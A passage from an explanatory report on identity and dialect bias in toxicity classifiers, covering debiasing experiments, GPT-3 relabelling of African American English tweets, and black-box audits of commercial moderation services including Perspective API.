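LMixin reduced the false positive rate on tweets with swear words by about a third, far more than any filter did. But it lowered accuracy by 4.6 points, which is nearly 590 extra errors on the 12,893 test tweets. Judging from the published F1 scores, annotators labelled at most about 250 of the 3,236 test tweets with swear words as benign, so the reduction amounts to only about 50 fewer false alarms. Most of the new errors were probably toxic tweets with swear words that the model missed, since F1 for that group fell from 97 to 88.

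Some of those misses may not be mistakes, however. Zhou and colleagues question the labels of some tweets, including a joke in which the writer complains of being so annoying that "I even piss myself off". They suspect that the annotators labelled it toxic because of the one rude word. A model that correctly classifies such a tweet as non-toxic is marked wrong, which lowers its measured accuracy.

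LMixin with the swear-word list also made the classifier more likely to flag harmless tweets that contained neutral identity terms. Zhou and colleagues couldn't build a separate LMixin model for identity terms, because each of the two identity lists matched only about 4% of the training tweets and the bias-only models were too inaccurate to use.

The results for slurs are hardly worth interpreting because they seem to come from only 14 benign tweets. Most models had an FPR of 85.7%, and LMixin with all three lists had 71.4%. Those percentages, together with the F1 scores, are consistent with the ordinary model flagging 12 of the 14 tweets and LMixin flagging 10.

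HateCheck, a set of test cases for hate speech detectors, provides better evidence on slurs. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, point out that the four systems in its original study handled harmless swearing almost perfectly but correctly classified only 18% to 40% of harmless reclaimed slurs. They argue that the models had seen plenty of harmless examples of ordinary swear words but few of reclaimed slurs. Large language models also struggle with these words. In the study of matched sentences, *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, 8 of the 13 harmless statements about Black people that GLM wrongly flagged involved reclaimed slurs.

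HateCheck's good results on swearing are compatible with the 65% false positive rate in the Founta data, because HateCheck tests only for hate speech and the Founta definition of abuse is broader.

Filtering with AFLite weakened the correlation between swear words and toxic labels, but the resulting model flagged harmless swearing slightly more often than the ordinary model did. The model trained on the easy subset flagged harmless swearing less often than any other filtered model, even though that subset strengthened the correlation. So a developer can't assume that removing a correlation from the data will remove the corresponding errors.

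The experiment shows that these filters barely affected false positives on swearing. It doesn't show that truly clean data would fail, because none of the filters came close to producing any. The correlation was still at least 0.58 in every subset. The FPRs for AFLite and the easy subset also varied by three or four points between runs, so their ranking might change with more runs.

Zhou and colleagues also tested the models on 3,000 sentences that other researchers had written so that the toxic ones contain almost no swearing, such as "Cheese is made by french people who smell". LMixin did better than ordinary training on these sentences and filtering did not, but every model did poorly. A classifier therefore needs to recognise politely worded hostility as well as learn that swearing is not always toxic.

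### Results for dialect and race

For dialect, the bias-only part of LMixin replaced the word count with the estimated probability that a tweet was in AAE. Zhou and colleagues measured the FPR on AAE tweets in the Founta test set. They also ran each model on 12,000 tweets by people who had reported their race in a survey.

| | Correlation of AAE with toxic label | FPR on AAE tweets | White authors' tweets flagged | Black authors' tweets flagged | Ratio |
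|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.41 | 16.8% | 7.2% | 12.6% | 1.74 |
| LMixin, dialect | – | 16.1% | 7.5% | 12.6% | 1.67 |
| Random third | 0.40 | 16.7% | 8.3% | 13.2% | 1.60 |
| AFLite | 0.36 | 16.8% | 7.3% | 11.6% | 1.59 |
| DataMaps, ambiguous | 0.30 | 16.0% | 6.8% | 12.2% | 1.80 |
| DataMaps, hard | 0.29 | 13.7% | 6.4% | 11.7% | 1.84 |
| DataMaps, easy | 0.53 | 19.5% | 8.5% | 16.3% | 1.94 |
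| Relabelled data | 0.35 | 12.7% | 6.9% | 10.6% | 1.53 |

The hard subset was the best filter for AAE. It cut the correlation between dialect and toxic labels by 30% and false positives on AAE by about a fifth, and F1 rose slightly. This makes sense if annotators consistently misread certain AAE expressions. The mislabelled tweets would then follow a pattern and be easy for the model to learn, while the correctly labelled harmless ones would be hard, so the hard subset would keep more of the correct labels.

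After filtering, the classifier flagged Black authors' tweets less often than before (11.7% instead of 12.6%), but the rate for white authors fell proportionally more, so the ratio between the two rates rose from 1.74 to 1.84. The difference between them hardly changed, from 5.4 percentage points to 5.3. Filtering therefore didn't close the gap, though a site that wants fewer wrongful removals might still prefer this model.

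The random third makes it harder to credit the other methods' ratios to debiasing. Training on a randomly chosen third of the tweets involves no debiasing, yet it lowered the ratio to 1.60, almost the same as AFLite's 1.59. The ratio fell because the classifier flagged more tweets from both groups. AFLite's advantage is that it flagged fewer tweets by Black authors.

### Correcting the labels

The last row of the table comes from a different approach, relabelling. Zhou and colleagues assumed that a tweet in AAE should have the same toxicity label as a faithful translation into white-aligned English. They gave GPT-3 four example translations from a linguistics text, such as "His ass is gonna get fried" becoming "He is gonna get fried", and had it translate AAE tweets from the training data. If a tweet had a toxic label but a classifier labelled its translation benign, they changed the tweet's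 label to benign.

Relabelling changed the labels of 954 of the 8,260 toxic AAE tweets, or 12%. One was a complaint about bad texters that ended "don't be mad if I forget about yo ass". GPT-3's translation ended "forget about you", which the classifier labelled non-toxic. Another tweet, which seems equally harmless, told someone to "take a day off man" after some mild swearing. It kept its toxic label because GPT-3 left a swear word in the translation. The method corrects for dialect only when the translation removes whatever made the classifier predict toxicity.

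Relabelling gave the lowest FPR on AAE tweets, 12.7%, and the smallest gap between Black and white authors in the share of tweets flagged. That share fell from 12.6% to 10.6% for Black authors and barely changed for white authors, which narrowed the gap by about a third, to 3.7 points. Yet dialect was still more strongly correlated with toxic labels after relabelling (0.35) than in the hard subset (0.29), so which labels are wrong seems to matter more than the overall correlation.

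Relabelling did modestly better than filtering on these measures. On AAE tweets, it beat the hard subset by one percentage point. Relabelling changed only a small part of the data and relied on a crude translator, so careful relabelling might achieve more.

However, the experiment did not control for the direction of the changes. Every correction changed an AAE tweet's label from toxic to benign, and no labels changed for tweets in white-aligned English. A model trained on fewer toxic AAE examples will probably flag less AAE whether or not the corrections are right. Flipping 954 toxic AAE labels at random would have shown how much of the improvement depends on choosing the right tweets. Wrong corrections would do harm by making a model miss more abuse in AAE, but the paper doesn't report how much each model missed.

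Three of the researchers who designed the method checked 50 of the changed labels and agreed with 84% of them. This suggests that around 150 of the 954 corrections were wrong.

Zhou and colleagues strongly caution against using this method in practice. GPT-3 was probably trained on few varieties of AAE, and it sometimes generates toxic text, which could make a translation more toxic than the original. They recommend using human translations, and annotators who speak AAE or are experts in it.

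Newer language models don't obviously solve the problem. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) reports that 18 of 19 models rated text as more toxic in AAE than in standard American English, although the average difference was small (0.091, compared with 0.774 for how professional the text sounded). Using such a model to relabel AAE tweets without translating them first may reintroduce some of the bias that relabelling is supposed to remove.

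Human annotators also need the right kind of expertise. Feminist and anti-racism activists labelled the Waseem dataset, but the classifier trained on it still labelled black-aligned tweets as sexist almost twice as often as white-aligned ones. Davidson and colleagues conclude that activists may have similar biases to other annotators. The activists knew a lot about sexism but may not have known AAE. The dataset also began with a keyword search, so the choice of tweets may explain part of the difference.

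### How far to trust the measurements

Most of these studies guess a tweet's dialect from its words. Spliethöver, Menon and Wachsmuth (2024), in *Disentangling Dialect from Social Bias via Multitask Learning to Improve Fairness*, tested the usual detector on equal numbers of tweets with and without an AAE label. Only 73% of the tweets it called AAE had that label, and it found only 64% of those that did. (The labels themselves come partly from the tweets' locations and local demographics, so they aren't certain either.)

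Random mistakes of this kind make a disparity look smaller. If a classifier's true FPR were 20% for AAE and 10% for other English, the detector's error rates would make the measured FPRs about 17% and 13%, so a 10-point gap would look like a 4-point one. But the mistakes may not be random. Davidson and colleagues warn that the detector may use some of the same words that toxicity classifiers have learned to flag. If it is more likely to label tweets as AAE when they contain swear words, it will exaggerate the gap.

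Using self-reported race avoids relying on the detector, but not all Black authors write in AAE, and the survey tweets have no toxicity labels. Zhou and colleagues assume that authors of all races are equally likely to write toxic tweets. If that is wrong, a perfectly fair classifier wouldn't have a ratio of exactly 1, so the remaining 1.53 may not be entirely error. If the sample has the same mix of authors as the full survey, only about 1,100 of the 12,000 tweets are by Black authors, and each flag rate for them has a margin of error of about two percentage points. Comparisons between models are more precise because every model scored the same tweets.

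The FPRs on AAE tweets are measured against the Founta annotators' labels, which may themselves be biased. For the same reason, Zhou and colleagues don't fully trust their F1 scores, which fell from 92.3 to 91.6 after relabelling. They also give no FPR for white-aligned tweets in the test set, so readers can't tell how much the gap between dialects narrowed when the FPR on AAE tweets fell from 16.8% to 12.7%.

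The results on the Davidson data add little. Its easy subset was 99.7% toxic, which left almost no benign tweets to learn from. LMixin raised the FPR on swear words from 63.6% to 72.7%, but these percentages would match an increase of a single tweet, from 7 to 8 out of 11.

Xia and colleagues had trained a model to hide dialect, but Spliethöver and colleagues trained one to recognise it alongside offensiveness, hoping that the model would then stop confusing the two. They used 45,000 online posts from the Social Bias Inference Corpus and kept the original labels.

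| Model learns to predict | FPR, AAE | FPR, other English | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness | 37.2% | 19.0% | 18.2 points |
| Offensiveness and dialect | 35.4% | 19.3% | 16.1 points |
| Offensiveness and four related labels | 33.1% | 18.1% | 15.0 points |
| All of these | 35.3% | 18.9% | 16.4 points |

The related labels, such as whether a post is lewd or targets a group, helped more than dialect did, and adding dialect to them made the gap slightly worse. In every version, the classifier wrongly flagged AAE posts almost twice as often as other posts. Errors in the original labels could explain some of this difference.

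### Words or grammar

If a few words cause most of the false alarms, a developer could focus on relabelling tweets that contain them. Harris, Halevy and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*, tried to separate the effects of swearing and grammar. They trained BERT on the Davidson and Founta datasets and applied it to 50,000 tweets that were very likely to be in AAE. In about 6,000 of these, they replaced swear words with milder ones, such as "butt" for "ass" or "man" for the n-word.

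| AAE tweets | Flagged by Davidson classifier | Flagged by Founta classifier |
|---|---|---|
| All 50,000 | 29.4% | 25.3% |
| With swear words | 98.6% | 95.7% |
| Same tweets, words replaced | 66.0% | 56.5% |

The replacements cut the flags on these tweets by a third or more, which is a large effect for changing one or two words per tweet. But most of them still counted as toxic. Across all 50,000 tweets, the replacements would lower the share flagged by only four or five percentage points.

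The procedure was imprecise. In a sample of 50 tweets, it removed all the swear words and kept the meaning in 78%. Bose, Pandey and Fund, in *[Re] Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*, repeated the experiment and confirmed that milder words lead to fewer flags, but the size of the effect depended heavily on the list of replacement words.

Grammar seemed to make almost no difference to how often tweets were flagged. Harris and colleagues searched for four kinds of AAE grammar, including "finna" for the near future and "he be" for habits. The Davidson classifier flagged between 27.5% and 29.3% of the tweets containing each kind, about the same as for all the AAE tweets.

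But that comparison can't show that AAE grammar is harmless to the people who use it. All the tweets were in AAE, so those without a listed phrase probably had other features of the dialect. The list also included "gonna" and "wanna", which are common in most informal English. Harris and colleagues recommend comparing AAE grammar directly with its standard equivalent.

Kim, Choi and Kim (*Not Safe for All*, 2026) made that kind of comparison with filters that screen requests to image generators. They had a language model rewrite 2,400 harmless image descriptions in five dialects, then checked whether each filter treated the versions alike. One open-source filter wrongly flagged 15.6% of the descriptions in standard American English, 32.4% in AAE and 43.8% in Chicano English. The toxicity score for a description of an unmade bed and an open laptop rose from 0.07 to 0.69 in AAE. The AAE version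 had spellings such as "sittin'" and "da window" but no swear words.

Unfamiliar spelling alone doesn't explain this. Kim and colleagues added random typos to the standard descriptions until they differed from the originals as much as the dialect versions did, as measured by a separate language-and-image model. The typos changed the FPR by less than half a point. The effect also varied between dialects. Indian English had the same FPR as standard English, and Jamaican English had a lower one. So the filter reacts to particular features of some dialects, which a list of swear words would miss.

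### Balancing dialects when the labels match

Kim and colleagues also retrained a filter on their own data, which included both toxic and harmless requests. They gave each dialect version the same label as the original, so the labels matched across dialects. They kept the total amount of training data fixed and varied how much of it was in dialect.

| Share of training data in dialect | Average FPR gap with standard English |
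|---|---|
| None | 11.5 points |
| 0.5% | 5.2 points |
| 1% | 0.1 points |
| Equal shares of all six varieties | 0.0 points |

Balancing eliminated the disparity here, on average over ten training runs, without reducing accuracy. This is the clearest success for balancing in any of the dialect experiments. In the Founta data, however, the gap in false "abusive" labels grew when Iftimie and Zinn gave two equally common dialects the same proportion of each label. Labelling errors are a plausible reason, since their AAE tweets kept any mistakes the annotators had made.

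The task was also much easier than moderating tweets. The harmless descriptions came from everyday photo captions and the toxic ones from dangerous requests, with nothing resembling a friendly insult or a reclaimed slur. The balanced filter classified almost 100% of them correctly. A language model wrote all the dialect versions, and no native speakers checked whether people write that way.

In Kim and colleagues' experiments, the gap had already almost disappeared at 1%, when the training data contained only about 40 descriptions and requests in dialect. This result is more encouraging than their claim that collecting balanced data for marginalised dialects is "practically infeasible".

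## Audits of commercial moderation services

In the experiments described so far, researchers mostly trained the classifiers themselves, so they could change the data and measure the effect. Many websites instead send their comments to a service run by a company such as Google, Amazon, Microsoft or OpenAI, and get scores back. Neither the site nor an outside researcher can normally inspect the training data, the labels or the model. Researchers can still test such a service with a *black-box audit*, in which they send it selected texts and compare the scores between groups.

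### Three audit designs

The simplest audit uses a labelled benchmark. The auditor sorts the texts by the group they mention, sends them all to the service and calculates the false positive and false negative rates for each group. These rates show what users might experience if their posts resembled the benchmark. But errors in the benchmark's labels can distort the rates, and texts about one group may be harder to classify than those about another.

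Auditors can avoid both problems by using sentence pairs that differ only in the group named, as in the counterfactual tests described earlier. They do not need toxicity labels and only have to judge whether both sentences deserve the same score.

Word attribution is more complicated. It estimates how much each word contributed to a score by hiding words and sending the text again. One common measure, the Shapley value, imagines revealing the words one at a time in every possible order:

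contribution of a word = average over all orders of (score just after revealing the word − score just before).

Suppose a service gives "gay wedding" a score of 0.40. With both words hidden, the score is 0.10. With only "gay" visible it is 0.50, and with only "wedding" visible it is 0.05. Revealing "gay" first raises the score by 0.40, and revealing it second raises it by 0.35, so its contribution is the average, 0.375. The contribution of "wedding", calculated the same way, is −0.075. The two contributions add up to 0.30, the difference between the scores with both words visible and both hidden. A 20-word comment has over a million combinations of hidden and visible words, so even an approximation takes many queries.

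### Five services in 2024

In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) used all three designs on five services. Between March and August 2024, they sent more than five million queries to Amazon Comprehend, Google's Natural Language API, Microsoft's Azure Content Moderator, OpenAI's moderation service and Perspective API. They repeated the benchmark and sentence-pair tests that summer and got consistent results.

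For the benchmark test, they took texts from four datasets and aimed for equal numbers of hateful and harmless texts, both overall and for each of eight groups. Each service returns scores for several categories, such as insults or threats, so they chose the categories that best matched each dataset and used the highest score among them. Each cell in the table gives the FPR, then the FNR, as percentages.

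| | ToxiGen | Civil Comments | HateXplain | Social Bias Inference Corpus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.2 / 51.9 | 7.5 / 8.1 | 44.2 / 20.0 | 12.9 / 25.1 |
| Google | 39.1 / 35.5 | 58.4 / 1.8 | 76.8 / 4.0 | 50.3 / 22.4 |
| Microsoft | 16.4 / 63.9 | 20.4 / 28.1 | 61.2 / 10.3 | 32.0 / 42.0 |
| OpenAI | 5.6 / 33.2 | 17.1 / 25.6 | 41.1 / 8.9 | 9.0 / 53.4 |
| Perspective | 1.2 / 75.4 | 3.3 / 20.9 | 42.3 / 20.6 | 21.8 / 55.0 |

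Perspective almost never flagged harmless ToxiGen sentences, but it missed three quarters of the hateful ones, most of which contain no slurs or swearing. On Civil Comments, Google's service caught 98% of the toxic comments but also flagged 58% of the harmless ones.

OpenAI's figures for ToxiGen are probably misprints. On a set that is half hateful, an FPR of 5.6% and an FNR of 33.2% would mean an accuracy of 80.6%, but the 2025 paper lists 70.3%. *Watching the Watchers*, an earlier version of the audit by Hartmann, Oueslati and Staufer, gives 33.2% and 56.0%, which don't match that accuracy either. An FPR of 3.3% and an FNR of 56.0% would reproduce both the accuracy and the F1 score in the 2025 paper. If those are the right numbers, OpenAI's service missed more than half of the hateful sentences instead of a third, and was no better than Amazon's at catching them.

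The choice of threshold explains some of these errors. Perspective missed 75.4% of the hateful sentences in ToxiGen, but its AUC was 0.83, which means it scored a random hateful sentence above a random harmless one about 83% of the time. If the scores of hateful and harmless sentences followed bell curves of equal width, a lower threshold could bring both the false negative and false positive rates to about 25%. A site that wants to catch more veiled hostility could therefore lower the threshold, but it would also flag many more harmless sentences.

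Hartmann and colleagues report false positive rates as high as 99% on ToxiGen, where Google's service did worst on sentences about Jewish and disabled people. The sample contained 400 sentences about Jewish people, half of them hateful. The service flagged 385, so it must have flagged at least 185 of the 200 harmless ones. Its pinned AUC was 0.49 for sentences about Jewish people and 0.41 for those about disabled people, no better than guessing. A different threshold therefore wouldn't have helped with the sentences about Jewish people.

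Using the highest score from several categories may have contributed to Google's high false positive rate. If one category responds to a topic instead of to hostility, every harmless text on that topic can cross the threshold. In *Watching the Watchers*, Hartmann and colleagues say they can't entirely rule out an error of their own, although the rate stayed high when they used different combinations of categories.

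### Differences between groups

The next table lists the groups with the lowest and highest pinned AUC for each service. Pinned AUC can be misleading when the share of toxic texts differs between groups, which is one reason to balance the test set.

| | Civil Comments, lowest | Civil Comments, highest | ToxiGen, lowest | ToxiGen, highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | LGBTQ, 0.85 | Disabled, 0.96 | Black, 0.68 | Female, 0.86 |
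| Google | Disabled, 0.45 | Latino, 0.73 | Disabled, 0.41 | Female, 0.76 |
| Microsoft | Black, 0.58 | Female, 0.73 | LGBTQ, 0.49 | Female, 0.71 |
| OpenAI | LGBTQ, 0.72 | Latino, 0.87 | Female, 0.82 | Disabled, 0.93 |
| Perspective | LGBTQ, 0.86 | Latino, 0.98 | Latino, 0.72 | Female, 0.90 |

On Civil Comments, every service except Google's had its two lowest AUCs on comments about Black people and LGBTQ people. Surana's small classifier, trained on the same corpus, also ranked comments about Black people and gay people poorly.

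The order of the groups changes with the benchmark, however. On HateXplain, the services of Amazon, Google and OpenAI all had their highest AUC on posts about LGBTQ people. OpenAI's service performed worst on this group on Civil Comments, so testing it on HateXplain alone would be misleading. The HateXplain sample may have been unbalanced, since the reported accuracies and error rates imply that about 59% of its posts were toxic.

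The overall error rates may be lower than they would be on a real site because, for Civil Comments and ToxiGen, Hartmann and colleagues calculated them only on texts whose annotators all agreed. This makes the labels more reliable but leaves out contested comments. Goyal and colleagues found large differences between groups of raters on about 12% of comments, few of which would have unanimous labels.

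### Swapping groups and hiding words

For the sentence-pair test, Hartmann and colleagues made 34 pairs of terms, each with a term for a marginalised group and one for the corresponding dominant group. They swapped the paired terms to make 25,738 sentence pairs from Dixon and colleagues' templates and 9,190 from HateXplain posts.

On average, terms for LGBTQ people raised the score for every service and in both sets of sentences. "Gay" had the largest effect, raising scores by an average of 0.24, compared with 0.05 for the broader LGBTQ label. An increase of that size could take a harmless sentence from 0.30 to 0.54, which is above a site's threshold if it is set at 0.5 but not if it is set at 0.8. Terms for women and Black people had small effects. Terms for Latino people mostly lowered the score compared with "white", perhaps because the training data contain little abuse of Latino people.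 If so, the services may also miss more abuse of this group.

Amazon's service reacted most strongly to terms for Muslims and Jews in harmless sentences, but not in hateful ones, where the score was presumably already high. OpenAI's service seemed the least sensitive to the choice of group. The test gives no reliable result for disabled people, who were missing from the templates and appeared in very few of the HateXplain sentences. Harmless HateXplain sentences were scarce overall, because 85% of the posts with a neutral identity term were labeled hateful.

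Google's service flagged many harmless texts about Muslims, yet swapping in a term for Muslims barely changed its scores. Hartmann and colleagues suggest that related words such as "Islam" caused the false alarms.

It's also possible that the service gives high scores to any mention of religion. "Muslim" and "Christian" would then both raise the score, and a sentence-pair test couldn't detect the overreaction because the difference between the two scores would be close to zero. The word attributions fit this explanation, since "mormon", "hindu" and "christians" were among the words that contributed most to Google's false positives, along with "tax" and "weapon".

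Hartmann and colleagues used word attribution only on misclassified texts from ToxiGen and HateXplain because it required so many queries. Even so, it took more than a million queries and, for Perspective and Microsoft, two weeks of continuous requests. Identity terms were prominent in the false positives of most services, and made up 26 of the 50 words that contributed most to Google's false positives. In the false negatives, positive words such as "lucky", "health" and "brave" often lowered the score of a hateful sentence.

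Two of the researchers then read a sample of 928 false positives and classified the likely cause of each, using the attributions as a guide. The table gives some of the categories as a share of each service's false positives.

| | Amazon | Google | Microsoft | OpenAI | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral text with an identity term | 20% | 18% | 27% | 15% | 6% |
| Factual description | 16% | 35% | 9% | 12% | 16% |
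| Harmless text with a slur | 16% | 5% | 16% | 13% | 23% |
| Counter-speech | 9% | 9% | 7% | 6% | 9% |
| Hateful, in the researchers' view | 3% | 3% | 2% | 10% | 13% |
| Unsure | 10% | 17% | 9% | 13% | 11% |

Counter-speech is a reply that challenges hate, often by quoting it. A site that removes such replies silences people who object to the abuse.

The "hateful" row matters for every error rate in the audit, because up to a quarter of Perspective's apparent false positives in this sample may have been correct decisions. The researchers thought that 13% of them were really hateful, and they couldn't decide about another 11%. These judgements are also uncertain, since the researchers agreed only moderately well when working separately, even after refining the categories together (Cohen's kappa was 0.61, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

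### Perspective after the balancing experiment

Perspective is a good long-term case because its developers published both the problem and a remedy. Jigsaw launched the service in 2017, and by 2021 it was handling 500 million requests a day. *Incident 13* in the AI Incident Database records early complaints about identity terms. Dixon and colleagues had published the developers' own balancing experiment by 2018, and later audits show how the public service treated identity terms.

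AlgorithmWatch's *Automated moderation tool from Google rates People of Color and gays as “toxic”* describes a review of 198 phrases in English, French and German. Google's tool gave "As a Black woman, I agree with the previous comment" a toxicity score of 0.32 and the version with "French man" a score of 0.03, so a disparity remained.

However, both scores are well below the thresholds of 0.7 or 0.8 that sites and researchers often use, so the Black woman's comment would usually have stayed up. Scores also varied between languages. A sentence introducing a story "as a gay man" scored 0.30 in English, 0.05 in French and 0.71 in German, so a remedy that works on English comments may not work on German ones.

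For *HateCheck* (2020), Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues tested Perspective more systematically that December. They asked 21 employees of organisations that work on online hate what moderation systems get wrong, and wrote 3,728 short test cases for 29 specific abilities. They used Perspective's score for attacks on identity, with a threshold of 0.5, and compared it with two BERT classifiers they had trained on the Davidson and Founta tweets. The table gives the share of cases each classified correctly.

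| Test | Perspective | BERT, Davidson | BERT, Founta |
|---|---|---|---|
| All hateful cases | 89.5% | 75.5% | 65.5% |
| Neutral statements that name a group | 84.1% | 20.6% | 58.7% |
| Positive statements that name a group | 54.0% | 21.7% | 52.9% |
| Reclaimed slurs | 28.4% | 39.5% | 33.3% |
| Counter-speech that quotes hate | 15.6% | 26.6% | 32.9% |
| Negated hate | 3.8% | 12.8% | 12.0% |

Perspective did far better than the BERT models on neutral statements such as "I live with two Muslims", where balancing was meant to reduce errors. But it wrongly flagged almost half of the positive statements, such as "I love immigrants", and nearly every sentence like "No Muslim deserves to die". It also flagged all 51 reclaimed uses of the n-word and of two forms of a slur for gay men.

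These failures probably have a common cause. Perspective tended to flag text that combined a group's name with a strong word, or that contained a slur, regardless of what the sentence meant. Adding neutral passages from Wikipedia articles gives a model few examples of harmless sentences that contain "hate", "die" or a slur. Röttger and colleagues suggest adding training examples of the specific types of text that a model gets wrong, but warn that these might introduce new biases.

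On *HateCheck* sentences that differed only in the group named, Perspective's accuracy was between 79.6% and 80.8% for all seven groups. The accuracy of the BERT model trained on the Davidson data ranged from 34.9% for women to 73.9% for gay people. Perspective's result is the strongest evidence in its favour, and it shows that a deployed service can detect explicit hate about equally well for several targets.

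But it doesn't show that the mention disparity was gone. At most about a quarter of those test sentences are harmless, so the accuracy figures mainly reflect how often Perspective caught hate. The seven groups (women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants) are also all frequent targets of abuse. Without men, white people or Christians for comparison, the test can't show whether sentences about these seven groups score higher than sentences about other groups. Röttger and colleagues caution that a good result only shows the absence of a particular weakness.

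The 2024 audit included those comparisons, and terms for LGBTQ people still raised Perspective's scores. But only 6% of Perspective's false positives in the coded sample were neutral texts with an identity term, the lowest share of any service. Perspective also flagged 1.2% of harmless ToxiGen sentences.

The audits suggest that false positives on plain statements of identity became fairly rare in English at ordinary thresholds, but the difference in scores never disappeared. The audits can't be compared directly to measure a decline, because each used different sentences and, in some cases, different scores. Balancing the data may explain only part of the improvement, since Google also replaced Perspective's models with a newer type in 2022. Perspective's low false positive rate on ToxiGen also came with the highest false negative rate of the five services.

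Perspective also did much better on data from its own developers than on other data. Jigsaw reports AUCs of 0.97 to 0.99 on its own held-out tests. Hartmann and colleagues measured 0.97 on Civil Comments, which Jigsaw published, and between 0.70 and 0.83 on the other three datasets. The original identity templates are public too, so any provider could have used them to adjust its model. This makes a small disparity on those templates weaker evidence than one on new sentences.

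### How people write

The balancing experiment concerned words that name groups, so there was little reason to expect it to fix a disparity based on who wrote the comment. Vanian (August 2019) reported in *Google's Hate Speech Detection A.I. Has a Racial Bias Problem* that Perspective often classified comments in African American English as toxic, citing research from the University of Washington, Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI.

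In *Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens?*, Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes (2021) used Perspective to score drag queens' tweets. Drag queens often insult each other affectionately, which linguists call mock impoliteness. Studies of LGBTQ speech describe it as a way of learning to cope with hostility. Dias Oliva and colleagues argue that if software ignores this social function, it may silence the people it should protect. They give ten examples of harmless tweets that Perspective wrongly flagged and ten of politely worded but hateful tweets that it missed.

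Comparing different people's tweets, unlike comparing sentence pairs, doesn't control for differences in what people write. If drag queens swear more than white supremacists, a toxicity classifier may score the drag queens' tweets higher even if it treats the same words alike for everyone. The higher scores would still be a problem for the drag queens, but masking or balancing identity terms couldn't fix it.

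A later project, *Existing 'toxicity' metrics and content moderators*, ran the twenty examples through the main available toxicity models and reports some improvement. This is weak evidence of progress. The original researchers chose the examples because Perspective got them wrong, so almost any other model would look better on them.

Ghimire's 2025 audit used the open model toxic-bert to score 10,000 tweets in AAE and 10,000 in standard American English. The gap in average scores was proportionally largest for "identity hate", at 0.046 for AAE and 0.005 for standard English, although both averages are small. At every threshold between the extremes, the model flagged a larger share of the AAE tweets, and Ghimire concludes that no "fair" threshold exists.

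That conclusion is too strong for this data. A site could equalise the flag rates with a separate threshold for each dialect, although it would have to guess how each user speaks. Ghimire also assumed that all 20,000 tweets were harmless and relied on a model to identify the dialect, so some of the gap may reflect real differences in what the tweets contained. His argument holds for a site with a single threshold. Changing that threshold affects how many people have tweets flagged, but in his data AAE tweets always get flagged more often.

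### Why audits can't identify the cause

Because toxic-bert and its Jigsaw training comments are public, outside researchers can retrain the model on balanced data and test it again. They cannot do this with the five commercial services. If a service still has a disparity, its provider may never have tried balancing, may have tried it without success, or may have undone the improvement in a later update. All three would produce the same audit results. These audits therefore show that disparities persist in tools people use, but they provide little evidence about whether balancing works.

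In *Watching the Watchers*, Hartmann and colleagues write that biases concerning women seem mostly rectified. They found that the services treated women relatively well in 2024, but they had no earlier measurements of these services to compare with, so the bias might have been small from the start.

Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI don't explain in detail how their services define hate speech. Google warns in the documentation for its Natural Language API, "You should not depend on the scores for reliability or accuracy." Because providers disclose so little, sites that pay for a service have to find its weaknesses themselves, and audits are expensive. In the Weizenbaum Institute's *Lost in Content Moderation* (2025), Hartmann says the five-service audit took more than a year.

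Perspective's developers at Jigsaw were unusually open, but Hartmann and colleagues point out in their 2026 paper on the service that Jigsaw never documented who its annotators were. If Perspective flags AAE too often, outsiders can't determine whether the annotators misread the dialect, followed unsuitable instructions or saw an unrepresentative set of comments. A developer would need to know which cause applies, because relabelling would address misread dialect, while an unrepresentative set would require collecting different comments.

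Jigsaw's public definition of toxicity requires both rudeness and a likelihood that people will leave the discussion, but its instructions let annotators apply the label if either was true. A rude joke that keeps a conversation going could therefore count as toxic in the training data. This could matter for affectionate insults, although nobody has measured how much of any disparity it explains.

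Hartmann and colleagues qualify their criticism of Perspective by noting that its failures are well documented partly because Jigsaw published model descriptions, training data and bias tests. Its closed competitors may be worse without anyone knowing.

### Updates and the end of Perspective

An audit describes a service only as it was when the auditor queried it. Jigsaw sometimes retrained Perspective without announcing it, and users couldn't keep using an older version. Hartmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which other researchers used a newer version of Perspective to rescore RealToxicityPrompts, a large collection of text snippets for testing language models. About 10,000 snippets changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way, which reduced the number labelled toxic by 49%.

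A change that large could easily alter a gap between groups. For example, suppose harmless comments about gay people score between 0.72 and 0.80, and similar comments about other people score between 0.52 and 0.60. At a threshold of 0.7, the service flags all of the first set and none of the second. If an update lowers every score by 0.15, the service flags neither set, and the FPR gap disappears even though the difference in scores has not changed. An auditor who sees only the flags might wrongly conclude that the company used a debiasing method.

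Repeated audits could detect such changes, but Perspective can't be audited after it closes on December 31, 2026. Jigsaw stopped accepting access requests in February 2026, so researchers without an account can no longer start an audit. Jigsaw attributes the closure to advances in AI and lower demand for a standalone tool, and it offers no direct help moving to another service.

To preserve some of the evidence, Hartmann and colleagues released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million text snippets from 77 public datasets. The archive contains scores and record numbers but not the texts, which researchers have to get from the original datasets. Some posts may no longer be available.

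With these scores, researchers can still compare groups on existing benchmarks, correct the labels or try other thresholds. They can't swap a group's name in a new sentence or hide a word to see how the score changes, because both require a working service. They also can't test Perspective on slang that appears after 2026. Hartmann and colleagues have asked Jigsaw to release its annotation guidelines and its model versions for each language. If Jigsaw released the models, researchers could run the same sentences through successive versions and find out when the disparities shrank or grew. To link those changes to balancing, they would also need a record of what Jigsaw changed in the training data each time.

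## Tests of large language models used as moderators

Most of the classifiers described so far learned what counts as toxic from labelled comments. A platform can now skip that step by giving a general-purpose language model its content policy in plain English and asking whether a post violates it. If skewed labelled comments were the only cause of disparities, a model used this way should treat groups alike. Tests of this approach can't show whether balancing works, though, because none of the researchers retrained a model on balanced text.

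In tests published between 2024 and 2026, most systems gave very low toxicity scores to friendly sentences that name a group, but they still handled slurs and dialect unevenly. Current models may behave differently, because newer models have replaced nearly all the ones tested, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Even an audit from November 2026 used GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2.

### How moderation by prompt works

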